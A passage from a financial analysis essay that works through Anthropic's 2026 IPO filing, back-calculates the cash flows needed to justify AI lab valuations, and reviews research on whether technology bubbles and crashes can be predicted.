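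Gompers and Lerner's estimate gives only a rough idea of how much all this added to prices. Venture fundraising rose by 83% in 2021. If each doubling of fundraising raises prices by 7% to 20%, the increase would have raised them by 6% to 17%, while the median early-stage valuation rose by 50%. Only part of the 83% can be due to managers' pay, since limited partners also wanted to invest more. But the calculation leaves out the money that hedge funds and other outsiders invested directly.

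A better test would compare managers on different contracts who bid for similar companies in 2021 and check whether those who depended most on fees paid more. The closest evidence is Robinson and Sensoy's finding that high-fee funds did no worse than others, even in booms. That counts against a large effect from the level of fees, but nearly all the funds they studied charged a fee of this kind, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one.

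The contracts clearly did affect who bore the cost afterwards. Venture funds raised a total of $392.7 billion in 2021 and 2022. At a 2% annual fee, limited partners would owe about $7.9 billion a year until the funds reduced their rates or wound up, whether or not the companies regained their 2021 prices.

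## Comparing an AI company's valuation with the cash it generates

A company that lists on a stock market has to publish its accounts, and people who earn no fees from a venture fund can help to set its price. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. It sold the new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

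### Counting the shares and unpacking the loss

A $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. But MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes a count of 13.4 billion from the prospectus, which would be worth $1.1 trillion at that price. The other 4.6 billion or so are presumably shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* noted the same ambiguity before the listing, when the expected price range gave two valuations. The larger count is normally the better one for a buyer to use, because most of those claims will probably become shares, each entitled to part of any future cash.

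The lenders' claims also explain the size of Anthropic's loss, which was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion and the shares it would have to hand over rise in value to $5 billion, it records a $4 billion loss, although no cash has left the company.

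In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the notes as already converted in practice, which seems right. The notes still dilute the other shareholders, because the lenders end up owning part of the company. The count of 18 billion shares already appears to include that dilution, so deducting the loss from earnings as well would count it twice.

Without the notes, the first half looks quite different, but the answer still depends on the measure.

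| First half of 2026 | Amount | What to know about it | $1.5 trillion ÷ twice the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | Mostly the rising value of the notes | None |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | Counts pay in shares as a cost | None |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.6 billion | Leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts | 463 |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion | Leaves out the same items, and depends on payment dates | 217 |

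Of the four measures, free cash flow is the closest to money that owners could take out. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $3.93 billion of cash from operations and $482 million of spending on equipment and buildings, which leaves $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Doubling that gives $6.9 billion a year, and at that rate the buyers would wait 217 years to get their money back.

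Part of the price also pays for Anthropic's cash. The company had about $131 billion at the end of June, by Mowshowitz's count, and the listing raised another $117.6 billion before fees. Subtracting both from the price lowers the multiple from 217 to about 180. But Anthropic has promised suppliers far more than the two sums combined, so a buyer could not withdraw this cash.

Doubling a half-year figure gives a kind of run rate, and the accounts give some support to the company's earlier one. Bloomberg reported a run rate close to $20 billion in March, and first-quarter revenue turned out to be $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year. For a company growing this fast, a multiple of past cash flow is of very little use on its own. It is more useful to ask how much cash the company would later have to generate to justify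 the price.

### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Suppose the buyers at the listing want to earn 10% a year for ten years, and that investors in 2036 will pay 25 times free cash flow for the shares. Ignoring dividends and new shares, the company must then be worth

$1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion

and its yearly free cash flow must be

$3.9 trillion ÷ 25 = $156 billion

That is about 23 times the current rate, which means growth of 37% a year for a decade. Both assumptions are debatable, and changing them changes the result a lot.

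| Return the buyers want | At 15 times free cash flow | At 25 times | At 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | $197 billion | $118 billion | $74 billion |
| 10% a year | $259 billion | $156 billion | $97 billion |
| 15% a year | $405 billion | $243 billion | $152 billion |

The multiple of 25 is generous. Under the formula for steadily growing cash, a buyer in 2036 who wanted a 10% annual return would pay 25 times the coming year's cash only if they expected that cash to grow by 6% a year forever. The middle of the table therefore assumes that Anthropic will still have years of fast growth ahead in 2036, or that investors will by then accept a lower return. The column for 15 is a better fit for a reader who expects Anthropic to be an ordinary mature company by then.

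If Anthropic increases its share count by 2% a year to pay staff or raise money, the required $156 billion rises to $190 billion.

The revenue required depends on how much of it becomes free cash flow. At the 21% share from the first half of 2026, generating $156 billion of free cash flow would require $735 billion of revenue. At 30%, it would require about $520 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so revenue would have to grow by around 23% a year for ten years to reach $520 billion. That is very demanding for a company of this size, but much less absurd than "217 times free cash flow" sounds, and far slower than Anthropic's recent growth. Keeping 30% of revenue as cash while paying for the computers may be harder.

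### What one good half-year can hide

Franzen reports that Anthropic attributed the improvement in its cash flow partly to the timing of customers' payments and its own payments to suppliers. If a customer pays $12 million in June for a year of service, all of it counts as first-half cash, although Anthropic still has to buy most of the computing for that service. A growing company can benefit from this for years, but the benefit shrinks when growth slows.

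Paying staff in shares also makes free cash flow look higher, because it uses no cash. Share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts totaled $2.3 billion in the half-year. If Anthropic had paid that amount in cash, free cash flow would have been about $1.1 billion and the multiple around 660.

The computing contracts are much larger. Tully counted $630 billion of them in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, or $441 billion. The total rose within a week. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that an amended filing put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including some signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that about $213.8 billion of this comes with a right to terminate or with conditions not yet met,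 which leaves about $682 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

These commitments differ from ordinary debt because Anthropic gets computing in return and needs it to serve customers. They become dangerous if Anthropic doesn't attract enough customers. Franzen notes that usage-based sales supplied 80% of first-half revenue and that many customers have made no long-term promise, while some of the computing contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

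The company must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, four quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, less than these payments alone. By 2030 the company owes $447.5 billion.

Anthropic could probably survive even if its revenue stayed flat. It would take in about $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the listing added $117.6 billion. After paying for the contracts, it would have roughly $105 billion for everything else, or $25 billion a year. Expenses other than computing ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half. The estimate leaves out contracts with no fixed amount, but it suggests that someone who bought at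 $83 has less reason to fear a quick bankruptcy than years in which the cash goes to suppliers instead of shareholders.

The low spending on equipment won't last either. Anthropic has mostly rented its computers, so its suppliers have paid to build the data centres. Tully reports that the company now plans in some cases to buy the chips itself and install them in centres that other companies run. One equipment lease involves $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest. If accountants treat a lease like this as a purchase on credit, most of the payments will appear as debt repayment, which the usual free cash flow formula doesn't subtract. An analyst reading Anthropic's later accounts should therefore subtract lease repayments as well.

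Even Anthropic's revenue needs adjusting before anyone compares it with another company's. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces at the full amount the customer pays, including the part the marketplace keeps. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that nearly half of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they kept, say, 20%, net revenue would be about 10% lower. Free cash flow is a good alternative because it would be the same under either method.

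Fried also reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who were breaking the company's rules, some of them probably to train rival models.

### How investors read the same accounts

In Anthropic's favour, it has used up little of the money it raised. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion to reach $16 billion of half-yearly revenue. PitchBook (2026), writing shortly before the filing became public, was much less favourable, counting $126.8 billion of capital and no free cash flow over the company's life. Both can be right, since one good half-year doesn't make up for earlier losses. But PitchBook describes the capital as "deployed", when most of it was still in the bank.

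Existing customers were also spending around nine times as much as a year earlier, based on the net revenue retention of about 900% that Rijo cites. Half of the Fortune 500 companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Fried, yet those payments make up less than 0.1% of their total expenses, so they have room to spend more.

The less favourable reading relies mainly on the third quarter. Revenue grew by 47%, or $5.4 billion, compared with 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

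The first should shrink as cheaper capacity arrives, and the second used no cash. But Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures said in Fried's article that Anthropic grew quickly at a high margin and made an operating profit, but that it has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments with no guarantee that customers will stay. Williams (2026), who read the whole filing, similarly concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the finances were better than expected, but that yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the computing.

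The disagreement is mostly about how much Anthropic will be able to charge. If its models stay ahead, it can charge enough to cover its contracts with plenty left over. If rivals catch up, customers who pay by usage can switch providers within weeks, but Anthropic's contracts run for years.

The accounts show that Anthropic does not sell below cost, a question that a16z's evidence of busy AI chips left open. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its operating costs, including computing for research but excluding share-based pay and donations. So venture capital is not simply subsidising its customers. This removes the crudest argument for calling the valuation part of a hype cycle, but it does not show that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion.

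The share price has not settled that question either. Anthropic first offered the shares at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and then raised the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They closed at $88.30 the next day.

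*Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) reports that by early December the shares were 20% above their first close, or about $117. The article's market value of $905 billion seems to count only one class of shares. Counting all 18 billion shares, the company was worth about $2.1 trillion. On the same assumptions as before, the free cash flow it needs in ten years rose from $156 billion at the listing price to $166 billion at $88.30 and then $219 billion at $117. Anthropic published no new quarterly results in those weeks.

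Investors also traded 857 million shares on the first day, equal to three quarters of the public offering. Many buyers were evidently willing to resell immediately. A listing replaces venture managers with people on different contracts, but it doesn't guarantee that the new owners plan to hold the shares for the cash they produce.

Seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares at $83 in a private sale. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing. Google has a cloud contract with Anthropic worth about $121 billion, so it has a reason to want Anthropic well funded regardless of what the shares return. A supplier's willingness to pay $83 is therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than an ordinary buyer's.

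### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI was still private when investors discussed valuing it at $1.4 trillion in October 2026, so it didn't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's. But the backwards calculation needs only the price, so anyone can do it before the accounts appear, then use them to see how far the company has to go. The table also includes SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

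| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at listing | $1.4 trillion under discussion | $1.7 trillion at listing |
| Free cash flow needed in ten years | $156 billion | $145 billion | $176 billion |
| Revenue needed, if 30% becomes free cash | $519 billion | $484 billion | $588 billion |

The middle row again uses a 10% return and a multiple of 25. Investors in a private company usually want a higher return because they can't sell when they like. At 15% a year, OpenAI would need $227 billion.

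At its listing, Anthropic was worth 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI would need revenue of about $63 billion a year to justify a $1.4 trillion valuation. If it has less, its investors are counting on faster growth or higher margins than Anthropic's. However, PitchBook's figures suggest that Anthropic was more efficient, with 37 cents of annual recurring revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with 16 cents for OpenAI. This comparison is rough because a large unspent fundraising round lowers the ratio without making the business any worse.

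The two laboratories together would need about $1 trillion of revenue. The analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried, estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, which he sees as a sign of how early it is for AI. The figure can also be read as a warning. Each company's target looks possible alone, but together they would need revenue equal to two thirds of that market, while Google and the Chinese developers compete for the same customers. Investors in disk drives overlooked the same problem in the 1980s. The best counterargument is that AI can replace work as well as software, and companies spend far more on wages than on software.

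SpaceX's valuation partly depends on Anthropic's. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, and total up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. These payments are a cost to Anthropic and revenue to SpaceX, so a fall in demand for Claude could hurt both companies. An investor who owns both is therefore less diversified than they may appear.

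The arrangement also makes their cash flows hard to compare. SpaceX pays for its data centres in advance, which reduces its free cash flow now, while Anthropic pays rent as it goes. An analyst would want to know how much of SpaceX's spending replaces worn-out equipment and how much pays for growth. Low free cash flow caused by growth spending can be a good sign if customers have committed to use the capacity, but a contract that either side can end in 90 days is a weak commitment.

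### A laboratory with almost no revenue

Neither test works for a laboratory that has no product. Suppose one raises $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. It has no free cash flow to divide the valuation by, and a forecast of its cash in ten years would be guesswork. A stake in it is priced more like an option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy something later and expires worthless if the right isn't used. The investor can lose no more than the price paid, and the possible gain has no fixed limit.

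The value comes largely from being able to stop. Imagine that the laboratory needs $1 billion for two years of research and another $9 billion to turn a success into a business worth $60 billion. The research has a 10% chance of working. An investor who had to commit the full $10 billion at the start would be paying it for an average result of $6 billion. But if the investor can wait for the research, the average cost is

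$1 billion + 10% × $9 billion = $1.9 billion

for the same $6 billion. A bad investment has become an excellent one, without any change in the science. Leaving aside the value of time, the chance of success could drop to about 2% before the investment stopped being worthwhile.

So a multibillion-dollar price for a company with no revenue isn't proof of a hype cycle. But the same reasoning can justify almost any price, because nobody can check whether the chance of success is 10% or 1%. A more useful calculation is how likely success must be to justify the price. Investors who want 30% a year for five years need the $5 billion laboratory to be worth $18.6 billion on average at the end. If the company would be worth $500 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the chance of success must be at least 3.7%. If later funding rounds halve the investors' stake, the chance must be at least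 7.4%. If success would make the company worth only $50 billion, the same dilution raises the required chance to 74%, which nobody could reasonably expect from untested research.

An outsider can then ask what result would change the odds, and when it is due. If the laboratory's valuation triples before any such result, the new price probably reflects what other investors are willing to pay. The date also matters because a laboratory that spends $400 million a year will use up its $1 billion in two and a half years. If it has no such result by then, it will need investors who are still willing to back the sector.

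Anthropic's early backers held an option of this kind and made a very large gain. That gain is a poor guide to the price of the next such option, because laboratories that failed don't publish the financial details needed to include them in the comparison.

### Who has received money so far

In spring 2026, PitchBook wrote that AI companies' exit values were untested. Since then, public investors have bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares at $83 each, more than they had ever put into a single listing.

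Smaller companies have also listed their shares, with worse results for buyers. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras had fallen sharply by early November, six months after it listed. The fall hurt employees who had kept their shares and investors who had bought at the listing.

Anthropic's existing owners sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion, less than 2% of the $119.5 billion that the public and private sales raised together. The company received the rest. If data firms record the listing as an exit worth more than $1 trillion, 2026 will look like a very good year for venture investors, even though hardly any of that sum has reached a pension fund.

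Most owners signed agreements not to sell immediately. MarketWatch sets out when the restrictions end, and the values below use the listing price.

| Date | Shares that owners may begin to sell | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by staff and by directors other than the founders | $26 billion |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million | $25 billion |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million | $25 billion |
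| January 19 | Up to 353 million | $29 billion |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million | $29 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

More follow after each set of quarterly results until, about a year after the listing, everyone can sell. The public offering covered only about 8.4% of the company, so the price of $117 shows what investors will pay for a small part of it. Nobody has yet tested what they would pay for the rest. (The release of so many shares is also a possible trigger for a fall.)

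A fund that is allowed to sell its shares can instead distribute them to its limited partners, and they count towards DPI at the price on the day of distribution. If a fund had distributed shares at $117 and the price had then fallen back to $88.30, investors who still held them would have had shares worth about a quarter less than the amount counted in DPI.

Much of the gain won't pass through venture funds. Of the 13.4 billion shares, 5.64 billion (42%) are non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, according to the registration statement. The founders and employees own some of the rest. Public shareholders can vote, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can choose most of the board, so outside investors can't force Anthropic to pay out its cash.

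Among the funds that do own shares, returns depend heavily on the price they paid. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.38 trillion, excluding the money raised in the listing. Before accounting for other dilution, that is 43% more than the $965 billion of the May 2026 round and 71 times the $19.4 billion in JSV's old list. A $10 billion fund that put $500 million into the May round had gained about $215 million at the listing price, or 2% of its size. A $100 million fund that had been able to invest $3 million at $19.4 billion would have made nearly as much, enough to return the whole fund twice.

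## Judging whether a boom or its end can be predicted

Most of these gains still exist only on paper, so they will last only if AI prices hold up until the owners can sell. Someone who says AI is a bubble could be making any of three predictions: that people who buy now will earn low returns, that prices will probably crash, or that the crash will come at a particular time. People often run these together, but a likely crash doesn't even imply a low average return. Suppose a share has an even chance of losing 40% or gaining 60%. The average result is

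50% × (−40%) + 50% × 60% = +10%

A pension fund that holds many unrelated investments like this share could sensibly buy it. An employee with all their savings in the share should be more careful. A bad period followed by a good one would turn $100 into $60 and then $96, so the employee would lose money even though the average return is positive.

### What happened after earlier run-ups

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline, and says nobody has found a systematic way to identify one. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested that claim on American industries between 1926 and 2014.

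The study defined a run-up as a return of at least 100% on an industry's shares over two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. Each run-up was dated from the first month that met these conditions, because dating it from the peak would have required hindsight. A crash was a fall of 40% or more at any point in the next two years.

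By these definitions there were 40 run-ups, and 21 of them crashed. An industry's chance of crashing in an ordinary two-year period was only 14%. The researchers then repeated the analysis for 31 other countries, where that chance was 24%.

| Rise over the previous two years | Share that crashed, US industries | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
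| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A steep rise therefore did make a crash much more likely. But the average return after the 40 American run-ups was 7% over one year and zero over two, about the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%:

(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) ÷ 40 ≈ 0%

Some shares have kept rising after a large gain. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years. Histories of bubbles leave out cases like this, which makes crashes look more inevitable than they were.

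A return of zero over two years is still poor, because investors could have earned interest on safe government debt. But the whole stock market did just as badly after these run-ups, so moving from the booming industry into other shares would have gained nothing on average. Switching might help even less with AI, because a trustee who sells AI shares to buy an S&P 500 index fund still has a lot of money in AI. Euronews (2025) reported that AI-related stocks had produced roughly 75% of the index's returns since November 2022.

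Returns were worse after the biggest run-ups. When an industry had risen by at least 150%, over the next two years its shares trailed the market by 10% and safe government debt by 28%. There were only 15 such cases, and the statistical evidence for low returns is marginal.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups were more likely to crash when volatility had been increasing, many companies were issuing shares, newer companies had risen faster than older ones, the price rise had accelerated, and the whole market was expensive. Heavy trading and, in the American data, sales growth didn't help to identify the run-ups that crashed, because they were common in all run-ups. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth is therefore weak evidence that its shares won't crash, although it matters a great deal for what they are worth.

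With only 40 cases, a few of the eleven features will seem to predict crashes by chance. The researchers corrected for this by limiting the expected proportion of false findings to 10%, and six features still passed. The 40 cases are also less independent than they look, because cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all boomed together in the late 1920s, and four technology industries did so in the late 1990s.

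Investors who knew that a crash was likely would still not have known when to sell. In the run-ups that crashed, prices rose another 30% after the run-up first qualified and peaked about six months later. Precious-metal shares rose a further 107% in the late 1970s. Someone who sold at the first signal and was judged on the next year's results could easily have lost their job before the crash. Greenwood and colleagues found it virtually impossible to beat the market over one year by selling on these signals. Over two years or more, combining the price rise with the other features did help, especially for investors who moved into safe assets. But investors at the time would not have had the researchers' knowledge of which features had worked.

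Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry study on data from 1871 to 1938 and obtained similar findings. They define a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the gains, and conclude that bubbles are extremely rare and that booms don't reliably predict crashes. This is compatible with the table, because a 53% chance of a crash is far above normal but still close to even.

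### Timing commitments to venture funds

Limited partners can also look at how much money venture funds are raising. Brown, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Can Investors Time Their Exposure to Private Equity?*, studied 1,845 venture funds that began between 1987 and 2013. Funds that began in years of heavy fundraising did worse, in absolute terms and relative to the stock market. The link was stronger for venture capital than for buyouts. The weak results so far of funds that began in 2021 fit the same pattern.

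An investor could try to exploit this by committing less when fundraising is high. Brown and colleagues tested several such rules, all committing an average of $100 a year. A result of 1.0 in the table matches the S&P 500, as in Robinson and Sensoy's work.

| How much the investor commits to new venture funds | Result |
|---|---|
| The same amount every year | 1.54 |
| Double in the better half of years and nothing in the others, with perfect foresight | 1.84 |
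| Double in the worse half of years and nothing in the others | 0.99 |
| Less when fundraising is above its recent three-year average | 1.43 |
| More when fundraising is above its recent three-year average | 1.62 |
| In proportion to what all venture funds raise that year | 1.20 |

Perfect foresight would have been worth a lot, but a cautious rule of committing less when fundraising looked high did worse than committing the same amount every year. Fundraising in 1997 and 1998 looked like a peak by the standards of the time, so an investor following the rule would have cut back then, but far more money arrived in 1999 and 2000. Other rules, which compared fundraising with the size of the stock market or counted money that managers had not yet spent, gained less than a quarter of what perfect foresight offered.

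Limited partners also control only part of the timing, because managers decide when to invest the money and when to sell. Funds raised a few years apart buy and sell in many of the same markets. Brown and colleagues found that even investors with opposite commitment strategies would have received their payouts at similar times.

The last row of the table may be the most useful to a pension trustee. An investor whose commitments grew in step with the whole industry's would have finished only 20% ahead of the index, instead of 54%, because much of the money would have gone into the worst years. Moderate increases in busy years did no harm, but the rule that made them never committed more than $200 in a year. Real investors' commitments can swing more than that. CalPERS committed $27 billion to private equity funds in 2007 and 2008 but only $2.2 billion in the next two years, though Brown and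 colleagues note that it had reasons besides timing.

Fundraising signals are mixed in 2026. American venture funds are on course to raise $145 billion, roughly 1.6 times the average for 2023 to 2025, so the cautious rule would cut a $100 commitment to about $40. But that total is a third less than they raised in 2022. Much of the money going into AI companies also doesn't pass through venture funds, so a trustee who watched only fundraising could miss a boom financed by other investors.

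### Whether every technology has a hype cycle

The research firm Gartner presents booms as more predictable. In its well-known curve, excitement about a new technology raises expectations to a peak. Expectations then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover more slowly as people find profitable uses. If most technologies followed this path, an investor could place AI on the curve and wait for the trough.

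Most technologies don't seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts in 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had roughly followed the curve. Many appeared on one chart and then vanished. The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The curve also has no fixed timescale, and its height represents Gartner's judgement of expectations rather than a price, so almost any history can be made to fit it afterwards.

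People who buy at the peak may not recover their money even if the technology itself recovers. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Radio became very popular, but the share price, adjusted for dividends, didn't regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television.

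*Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2019 book by Goldfarb and Kirsch, is about why some technologies attract bubbles and others don't. It draws on newspapers and financial records from the time to compare 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. The sample includes technologies that had no boom and bust, such as lasers and polyester, because a study of only famous bubbles couldn't rule out that technologies without bubbles had all the same features.

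They found that a bubble is more likely under four conditions: it is uncertain who will make money from the technology and how, investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it, a persuasive story leads many people to expect the same future, and inexperienced investors can easily take part.

Electric lighting shows how much the last condition can matter. In Cleveland, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed the company that followed. They mostly kept their shares, which hardly traded. In London, a company founded to sell Brush's lighting system was soon part of a speculative boom. Small investors could buy shares on the London Stock Exchange and had up to two weeks to pay, so some bought shares they couldn't afford. In mid-May 1882, the company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

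Before they list, AI companies resemble the Cleveland case more closely, because they sell shares mainly to institutions and wealthy investors. But the Cleveland investors seem to have bought shares for income, while a venture fund has to sell its shares. Professional investors can be inexperienced too. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

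Goldfarb and Kirsch's university claimed more predictive power for the four conditions than they did in their book. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) reports that the conditions separated speculation from reasonable risk-taking in all 30 newer test cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch say only that the conditions make a bubble more likely, and that one can form without them or fail to form when they are present.

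Their definition also makes the results look stronger than they are. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and people were telling recognisable stories about the technology, so the finding that bubbles go with novices and stories is partly circular. Comparing technologies that had any boom and bust with those that had none avoids this problem and is therefore better evidence. But it cannot be used to predict when a boom will start or end, because a technology can meet all four conditions for years.

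### How prices can crash without anyone making a mistake

Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish foolish investments from reasonable bets that turn out badly. Pástor and Veronesi's model shows how reasonable bets can produce the whole rise and fall, so a crash need not mean there was a hype cycle. Janeway and colleagues describe the model's steps, which a simple numerical example can illustrate.

At first only a few companies use the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Suppose one of them should generate $5 million of cash next year, growing by 4% a year. If it fails, investors with many other holdings will barely notice, so they accept a return of 8%. By the formula for steadily growing cash, the company is worth

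$5 million ÷ (8% − 4%) = $125 million

Early trials then go well, and investors double their forecast to $10 million. The company's value also doubles, to $250 million. The good results persuade businesses everywhere to adopt the technology. From then on, a disappointment would hurt the whole economy, including investors' other holdings and perhaps their jobs. They can no longer diversify away the risk, so they want 12%. Even if they now forecast $12 million of cash, the company is worth only

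$12 million ÷ (12% − 4%) = $150 million

The price has fallen 40% from its peak, enough to count as a crash in Greenwood and colleagues' study, even though the business is doing better than ever and no investor overpaid at any point.

An investor in the model could have sold at the top only by knowing in advance that the trials would succeed. If the trials had failed, the technology would have stayed small and its risk would never have spread. When we look back at railways or the internet, we see only technologies that the economy adopted, so the crash seems easier to foresee than it was.

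The model fits some parts of the internet boom better than others. The online retailer eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, on 1999 revenue of $30 million. Toys "R" Us took in that much in a day and made a profit of $376 million that year. eToys shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001. A higher required return can't explain a fall to almost nothing, which happened because the expected cash never came.

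If AI prices fall but analysts' cash-flow forecasts hold up, investors are probably demanding a higher return, as in the model. If the forecasts collapse too, overoptimism becomes a better explanation, though a reasonable forecast can also turn out badly wrong.

### Testing for explosive prices

Some statisticians try to detect bubbles from prices alone. They start from the idea that share prices normally follow something close to a random walk, in which today's price is yesterday's plus an unpredictable change. During a bubble, people buy because the price has risen, which pushes it up faster. The price then grows in proportion to its own level:

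today's price = δ × yesterday's price + an unpredictable change

In a random walk, δ (delta) equals 1. If δ is 1.001, the price tends to grow by 0.1% every trading day, which would double it in a little under three years.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, use a test of this kind that works as follows:

1. Take an initial stretch of daily prices and estimate δ.
2. Add the next day's price and estimate δ again, repeating this to the end of the data.
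3. Each time, multiply the number of days by the amount by which δ exceeds 1.
4. Compare the result with a threshold that a random walk would exceed only about 10% of the time.
5. Date the start of a bubble to the first day above the threshold, provided that the result stays there for at least two months.
6. Date the end to when the result drops below a separate threshold and stays there for a month.

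The test multiplies the number of days of prices by the amount by which the estimated δ exceeds 1. With 1,000 days and an estimate of 1.001, the result is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The starting threshold is the natural logarithm of the number of days divided by ten, or 0.69, so the test would detect a bubble if the result stayed above that level for long enough. An estimate of 1.0005 would give 0.5, which is below the threshold. The ending threshold is five times the starting one because prices behave differently after an explosive phase. By this definition, a bubble can end while the result is still above the starting threshold.

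An older version of the test assumes that volatility is constant, so it gives false alarms in turbulent periods. It found explosive prices in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies between 2022 and 2026. Sarkar and Wells' version, which allows volatility to change, found them in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron.

| Shares | Dates of the explosive period |
|---|---|
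| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Alphabet and Micron | From October 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Nasdaq index, 2020 to 2026 | None found |

The dates are less exact than they look. Elsewhere, the same paper gives different dates for Nvidia's bubble, from January to August 2024. Only Micron's δ was clearly above 1 at the 95% confidence level. For most of the other companies, the range of plausible values included 1.

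Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) reached a different conclusion about the Nasdaq in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*. Using a test that can detect several bubbles in one series, they found speculative bubbles in the index and in six of the seven largest American technology companies between December 2022 and January 2025. Because the conclusion changes with the statistical method, it is a weak basis for a large investment decision.

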